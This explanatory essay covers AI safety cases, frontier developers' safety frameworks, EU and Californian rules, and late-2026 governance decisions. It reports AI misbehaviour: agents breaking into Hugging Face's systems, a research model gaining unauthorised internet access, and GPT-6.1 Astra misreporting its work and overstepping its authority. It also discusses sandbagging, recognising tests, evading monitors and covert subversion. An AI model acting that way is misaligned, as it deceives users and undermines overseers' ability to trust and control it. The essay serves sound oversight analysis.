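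Different readers will give these criteria different weights. A standards body that writes for fifty companies needs transferable and stable claims, so it might require every developer to identify hazards. The board that approves the coding agent needs a claim about that version and its tools. An engineer who later investigates a breach needs the logs of individual sessions, but the board could not tell what to conclude from 30,000 of those logs without an argument. No single level suits all three readers, so the company needs a chain of claims in which each reader can stop at the level they need and go into more detail when something looks doubtful.

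Review time rises quickly with the depth of the argument. If every claim rests on five others, an argument with four levels contains 156 claims, and one with five levels contains 781. At 20 minutes per claim, a reviewer would need 52 hours for the smaller argument and 260 for the larger. The extra level is justified where the decision depends on it, as with BMW's assumption that sensors fail independently, but one sentence is enough for the colour of the agent's warning messages.

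To check whether a claim is too abstract, authors can ask if it could be true of an unsafe system. "The company identifies hazards before release" could be, since a company might identify a hazard and release the product anyway. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* gives a similar example from ISO 26262, the standard for faults in vehicle electronics. If a carmaker's description of its system does not require the car to respond to potholes, engineers who follow the standard will not look for failures to do so. They could truthfully report that they had analysed all malfunctions, even though the car drives into potholes at full speed.

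An unsafe system could satisfy almost any single claim in a safety case, so that possibility alone is not a reason to reject a claim. For example, an agent that never leaves its workspace could still write insecure banking software inside it. An author should therefore describe the unsafe system that would satisfy the claim and look for another claim that excludes it. The coding company might find one about security reviews. If it finds none, it has to add one or reduce what it concludes. Waymo combines two levels of claim for this reason. Favarò and colleagues call for criteria of both kinds because a low average collision rate could hide dangerous behaviour in one rare situation, and a system that behaves well in selected situations could still have a high overall rate.

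A claim is too detailed if it could become false while the system remained just as safe. "The agent asks for confirmation in a blue window" becomes false when a designer changes the colour, and somebody then has to review the safety case unnecessarily. After many such false alarms, people may stop reading them. "The agent waits for confirmation before it deletes a file" would stay true after the redesign but become false if the agent stopped waiting.

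Authors should not remove a detail just because it changes often. The version number in the claim about 1 in 10,000 sessions changes with each release, and deleting it would save work, but nobody knows whether a new version is as safe as the old one until someone has checked. The colour of the window can be left out because engineers understand why it doesn't affect the files. They don't understand the effects of retraining a model that well, so the version number has to stay.

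## How frontier AI developers link frameworks to release decisions

Waymo keeps its safety case separate from the approval of each software release, and frontier AI developers divide their documents in a similar way. A company commits in its standing safety framework to what it will test and when it will hold a model back. It publishes its findings on particular models, and its reasons for considering the remaining risk tolerable, in a system card, model report or risk report.

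METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* is an early comparison of three developers' frameworks. METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that all three developers had set conditions for halting development and deployment if their safeguards proved inadequate. They also planned to test models during training and before and after deployment, and to explore oversight by boards or outsiders. Their frameworks have since diverged.

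### What three companies promise

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Preparedness Framework (2025); Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3 (2026) | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3 (2025) |
| General promise | Sufficient safeguards before release at "High" capability, and during development at "Critical" | Published safety goals and regular risk reports | Tests for "critical capability levels", and a safety case once a model reaches one |
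| Document on a model | System card; model report | System card; risk report, which may cover several models | Model card; framework report |
| Who decides | Company leaders, advised by a Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | A corporate governance body |
| What blocks release | Remaining risk above the acceptable level | The company's own judgement of the risk | A safety case the governance body finds inadequate |

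Google DeepMind gives the safety case the most formal role. When a model reaches a critical capability level, such as one for cyberattacks, the company's governance body must accept a safety case before general release. A model below every critical level doesn't need one, so the release decision for most models depends on the tests that placed them there. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro could not tell whether the company had used the case to approve a release.

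Anthropic used to promise to pause if its safeguards fell short. In February 2026 it dropped that promise for cases where it has no significant lead over competitors. It reasoned that the world might become less safe if careful developers paused while others carried on. The policy therefore no longer stops a release automatically, and the risk report matters more.

OpenAI ties its rules to capability thresholds. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), "High" capability means a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" means it could create unprecedented ones. The company tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders can approve or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the leaders' decisions.

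A model that reaches a risk threshold can still be released. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, and the company still released it. Under the framework, release depends on whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough, and somebody has to argue that they do for each model.

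The rules for that argument are in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May to explain how the company's practices meet new legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026). The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of OpenAI's own approach. The *Frontier Governance Framework* sets numerical thresholds for severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, and sorts capabilities into risk tiers. In the highest cyber tier, for example, a model can find and exploit unknown security holes in many well-protected critical systems without human help.

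Before deployment, OpenAI runs tests that indicate whether a model may have reached a new tier. If the results are worrying, it seeks confirmation from human experts, red teams and outside evaluators. It treats what testers get out of a model as a lower bound on its abilities, because users may find better methods. It has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. If the remaining risk is too high, the company does not deploy the model until it has added enough safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, it records why, along with the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might fail.

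These are good rules for handling uncertainty, but OpenAI's criteria for accepting risk include no maximum probability of severe harm. Buhl and colleagues, by contrast, gave their hypothetical developer a numerical limit against which a reviewer could compare the evidence. OpenAI describes its decision on whether a model has reached a threshold as a holistic judgement. Two competent reviewers could therefore accept the same test results and still reach different decisions about release, with no agreed way to settle the disagreement.

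OpenAI's tiers for loss of control, most of which it calls exploratory, are harder to apply than its tiers for cyberattacks. A model belongs in the middle tier if, among other things, it can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods. A model with this ability could sandbag, or deliberately underperform, so evaluators cannot tell from a low score which tier it is in.

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that by August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds the company had largely drawn up in 2023.

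### The same pair of documents in law

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, and developers can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53, is binding. Both require a standing document and a separate document for each model.

| | EU Code of Practice | SB 53 |
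|---|---|---|
| Standing document | Safety and Security Framework, with risk tiers and criteria for accepting risk | Frontier AI framework, with the developer's thresholds, assessments and safeguards |
| Document for each model | Safety and Security Model Report | Transparency report, which may be part of a system card |
| Content on risk | Why the risks are acceptable, with what safety margin, and what would invalidate the reasoning | Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played |
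| Main reader | The EU's AI Office | The public |
| Test for going ahead | The developer finds the risks acceptable by its own criteria | The developer publishes the report and follows its own framework |

The EU model report is close to a safety case. In it, the developer has to justify a conclusion about one model and describe how it decided to proceed and whether outsiders influenced the decision. OpenAI promises to record the foreseeable conditions under which its reasoning may no longer hold, which is almost the code's exact wording. Under the EU rules, OpenAI also reconsiders at least every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*.

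SB 53 requires a large developer, meaning one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, but not to show that the risk is acceptable. The developer could report a serious danger and still release the model if its own framework allowed this. The law adds a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, which includes breaking a promise in the framework or making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. This makes existing promises more reliable, but it also gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises, because it is harder to prove that the company broke them.

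OpenAI uses the Frontier Governance Framework as its Californian framework and as the public summary of its European one. This is efficient, but using the same document in both legal systems does not mean that both authorities have checked the same thing. Officials receive a justification for each model under the European code, whereas the Californian act mainly provides summaries to the public.

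### Safety cases for training

Most of these rules apply when people outside the company get access to a model. In July 2026, during a test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The damage came from an unreleased model, so no release review could have prevented it.

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI admits that it does not yet meet that standard and calls safety cases "an aspirational north star we are building towards". It doubts that they can soon be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level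 of capability brings complexity that nobody had planned for.

The initial guidelines, which Zvi Mowshowitz summarises in his newsletter, thezvi, cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of incidents. Under the technical safeguards, developers would review the training tasks and the graders that award rewards, measure how well the model follows its developers' intentions, and track whether it recognises tests. They would also contain and monitor the model. They would not train on its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts, because a model rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning might learn to leave out the harmful parts.

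Under the operational guidelines, staff would write dissents as "pre-mortems", in which they imagine that the run has gone wrong and explain how. The research lead, the Head of Safety and the Chief Scientist would approve the run. The company would need to be able to pause the run and return to an earlier version of the model, and it would have to list the remaining risks. After an incident, it would look for the root cause and publish its findings.

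Nearly all of the guidelines describe activities, so OpenAI would have to add claims about outcomes to turn them into a safety case. It might argue, for example, that the monitor detects at least 99% of attempts to leave the test environment, and that any it misses could do only limited damage because the network has no outside connection. This argument would fit naturally in the list of remaining risks. Mowshowitz welcomes the guidelines overall but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count an attempt as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it.

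A developer can test the finished model when writing a safety case for its release, but a safety case for training describes a model that is still changing. The developer could approve the training run in short periods and renew the case at each checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), with new tests and a rule for when to stop. The case would then have to show that the model could not become dangerous between checkpoints before monitoring detected the change.

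### Reviews at three stages

Seven weeks later the company described how it applies such reasoning from training to release. In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, it distinguishes three stages and requires a safety review before a model advances to the next:

- Research, in which staff train, test and use the model inside sandboxes, meaning closed computing environments.
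- Internal deployment, in which employees use it for practical work.
- External deployment, in which people and organisations outside the company get access.

OpenAI relies on different protections at each stage. During research it is least sure of the model's behaviour, so it depends mainly on containment and monitoring, and it now trains frontier models without live internet access. Once employees start using a model, they can give it access to the wider internet and to the company's messages and code, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of the post. Containment then offers less protection, and the company depends more on the model's alignment, controls in the surrounding software and real-time monitoring.

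In Clymer and colleagues' terms, the company starts with a control argument and moves towards a trustworthiness argument as the model gains access. The company cannot simply reuse evidence from one stage at the next. A model may have behaved perfectly for a month in a sealed environment because the environment contained nothing to steal. The review before internal deployment therefore needs evidence of how the model behaves with real permissions, which is hard to collect before anyone grants them. One option is to widen access gradually, with each small group of users supplying evidence for the next.

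OpenAI tests its containment by having teams of its strongest models try to escape. This is more demanding than a fixed checklist, and it becomes harder as the models improve. However, it depends on the models making a real effort, and a model could leave a weakness unreported in order to use it later. The company therefore also needs human testers or an independent measure of how hard the models tried.

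A training incident on 20 September shows why the reviews need measurements as well as descriptions. An OpenAI research model gained limited internet access it was not supposed to have. According to Mint, the monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours after that. It would have been true throughout the incident to say that OpenAI monitors its models and can shut them down. OpenAI then halted training and testing of its most capable models, for eleven days according to IT之家, and built a control room that can stop further output from research models within 35 seconds of an order. The 35 seconds exclude the time people need to notice an alarm, understand it and give the order, which may have accounted for most of the delay in September.

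OpenAI adds that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review the determinations at each stage and that the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees them. The word "may" leaves it unclear whether the group reviews every move from one stage to the next.

The company's tone had also changed since September. In November it said that it had already introduced safety cases as a process and that they slowed its releases. This is compatible with the earlier admission, because a company can require safety cases before any of them meets an aircraft maker's standard. But "we have a safety case" may then refer to anything from a first attempt to a rigorous argument, and outsiders need to read the document to know which.

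### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to launch a successor to GPT-6 Astra in October 2026. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The explanation came from Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, in an interview with the *Wall Street Journal*. In the passages thezvi quotes, Jain named two respects in which GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than its predecessor:

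- Honesty about its work. The model did not always tell users truthfully what it had or had not done.
- Staying within its authority. It pushed ahead with tasks without asking for permission and sometimes reached for outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

The model had also improved by becoming less "lazy", meaning less inclined to give up when a task became difficult. Mint reports that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. A model that has learned to overcome obstacles might also try to get around a missing permission. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that anything regarding safety and alignment involves a trade-off, and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

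The height of the bar is not public, and Jain's published remarks gave no scores for either model and no description of the tests. It is also unclear whether the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and whether anyone had written a safety case for the model and found it inadequate. If the bar was GPT-6 Astra's performance, somebody would still have to argue that GPT-6 Astra was safe enough to serve as a baseline. Mint reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

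The two findings also do not fit the Preparedness Framework neatly. Its tracked categories cover what a model can do in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI research, but OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it tended to mislead users and exceed its instructions. The company had released a predecessor that crossed its highest threshold for cyber capability. Both decisions may have been right, but an outsider could not have predicted them from the published framework alone.

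Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision to hold back the model as part of the normal course of business, since it would not have been good for users. By his account, the decision was partly about quality. In November, however, OpenAI cited the same model as one it had held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

A company does not need a safety case to withhold a product, so the missing details matter less for this decision than for the next one. OpenAI hopes to train further models from the same base. If it keeps adjusting candidates until one passes the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, that pass will be weaker evidence than a pass at the first attempt, just as one clean series of trials means little after 19 failures. A reviewer of the successor would want to know how many candidates OpenAI tried and whether it kept some tests out of the adjustment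 process.

### Outside reviewers

Anthropic's risk report on its model Claude Opus 4.6 assessed the risk of sabotage, in which the model itself would act against people's intentions and so help cause a catastrophe. Anthropic judged this risk to be very low but not negligible. In a review published in March 2026, METR agreed with the conclusion but wanted Anthropic to strengthen parts of the reasoning. One concern was that the model might recognise some alignment tests as tests.

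A reviewer can agree that a system is safe enough and still find that the written argument does not establish it. If METR's confidence rested partly on considerations missing from the report, the next version should include them, because a decision-maker who reads only the report would otherwise miss them. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, so METR's criticism came too late to affect that release, though it could improve later reports.

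Assessors who work inside a company could comment earlier. In September, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. On 16 November, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which involves METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI says the four organisations' work on training and internal use complements its own safety cases (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

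Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers. The team has divided the question into four claims, which are of different kinds and have different weak points.

| Claim | Kind of evidence | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not give models an incentive for subversion | Process: training data, rewards and records of changes | A harmless-looking reward may have side effects |
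| Strong tests and red teaming do not bring out subversion | Product: test results | The model may recognise the tests |
| Models have not attempted subversion in internal use | Product: operating data | Monitors may have missed an attempt |
| Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | Confidence in the monitoring | The model may act without writing its reasoning down |

The claim about internal use depends on the claim about detectability, because a clean record from months of internal use is much weaker evidence if monitors cannot detect subversive reasoning. A safety case would have to show this dependence and add a claim about how much damage an undetected attempt could do. OpenAI has given Apollo access to unreleased models, checkpoints and training records, far more than the reviewers of DeepMind's case had.

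Critics reply that the assessors still see much less than an employee does. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial with employees who are not on an approved list, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI answered that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

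This restriction affects some claims more than others. Apollo can test a model's behaviour without talking to anyone, but if managers ignored a warning during a training run, the people most likely to mention it are colleagues nobody thought to put on the list. Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI can also ask for confidential information to be removed from the reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

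### Risk reports instead of safety cases

In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research argues that people who want openness from AI companies should ask for risk reports rather than safety cases. A safety case argues for a conclusion chosen in advance. Greenblatt had argued earlier that if powerful AI arrives within a few years, companies are unlikely to be able to make such a case to a high standard, and unlikely to stop voluntarily for that reason. A company in that position would be under pressure to present a weak case as a strong one. In a risk report, it could state how large it believes the risk to be.

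Suppose a company's safety staff privately estimate a 2% chance that a new model will cause a catastrophe within a year, and the acceptable limit is 0.1%. They could not honestly write a safety case, but they could write an honest risk report, and a legislator who read it would learn that the company was about to take a risk twenty times the limit. If the law required only safety cases, the legislator might instead receive 200 pages on how thoroughly the company had tested its model.

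The strongest objection to using risk reports instead of safety cases is that a risk report doesn't oblige a company to act. A company could report a 2% risk, release the model anyway, and defend the decision by saying it had disclosed the risk. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the company, which must delay the release if it can't show that the model is safe enough. Companies also have much the same motive to understate the danger in a risk report as in a safety case. To check whether the figure should be 2% or 10%, outsiders would need to see the claims and evidence behind it, and a report that included these would start to resemble a safety case with a different conclusion.

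A safety case is more useful than a risk report when a regulator can refuse a company permission to proceed, because the regulator can reject the case. When nobody has that power, as is largely true of frontier AI in the United States, an honest estimate of the risk is more useful than a case written to justify a decision the company has already made. A rule could also require both, with a risk report for every major model and a safety case from any company that wants to proceed above a certain level of capability. A company whose safety case failed would still have to publish its estimate of the risk.

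In late 2026, OpenAI paused training and withheld a model, and Anthropic postponed one. These decisions complicate Greenblatt's premise that companies will not stop on their own. But both companies stopped for weeks rather than years, and both asked for common rules so that caution would not make them fall behind competitors.

### Commitments since October 2026

On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company would begin the main training of its next model in January instead of November. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he attributed the delay of at least six weeks to a higher safety standard, not to any incident, and that he would extend it if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its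 internal systems. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) notes that smaller research projects continued.

The number of repaired faults is process evidence. Judging how much safer the company has become would require knowing how serious the faults were and how many are left. The announcement would also be easier to assess if Anthropic had published what would count as satisfactory progress in January, because without published criteria, the people who decide whether to resume training can also choose the test.

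Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future models. Amodei wants to prevent AI systems from speeding up their own development beyond human control and recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. An auditor can easily check that 14 days have passed, but whether the wait improves safety depends on what the staff learn during it and whether a bad result would extend it.

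Amodei's proposals for federal law would require companies to assess risks before each training run and before internal use, not only before commercial release. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and a regulator could prohibit the release of any that proved too dangerous. The proposals would also block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. This would impose on the whole industry the kind of stopping rule that Anthropic no longer applies to itself in every case.

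Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, and the limits could move as safeguards improve, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first threshold would concern whether a developer can reliably monitor its model's behaviour. They suggest perplexity as one common yardstick of progress. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and a lower value means better prediction.

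Perplexity is easy to calculate and hard to dispute if every company uses the same texts and divides them into tokens the same way. But it measures only the bare language model. Two systems with equal perplexity can differ greatly in what they can do if one has had more reinforcement learning or has access to better tools. A company could therefore use a perplexity threshold to determine when it must write a new safety case, but the evidence for that case would have to come from other tests. OpenAI wants to use the measure alongside other evaluations.

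Common thresholds need somebody to maintain them. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the body is provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) and that the three companies hoped to launch it without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

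The fullest account of SAFA's planned work is 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, a Chinese article based on The Information's reporting. SAFA would support outside testing before deployment, set rules for reporting incidents, specify how companies should carry out their voluntary safety commitments, and accredit auditors. Its planners had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself or leave testing to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The first round of assessments would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download.

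A standards body could settle some of the questions that each company now answers alone. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes OpenAI as saying that standards can create shared definitions of high-quality evidence and agreed baselines for safeguards. If SAFA specified, for instance, how a developer must show that a model stays within its authority, readers could compare GPT-6.1 Astra's successor with a rival from Anthropic or Google. The companies that have to meet the standard would also write it, and some people in the industry worry that they could use it to keep out competitors. Accredited auditors would offer some protection against a standard that is too lenient, but only if they are allowed to publish the cases in which they thought a model unsafe even though it met the standard.
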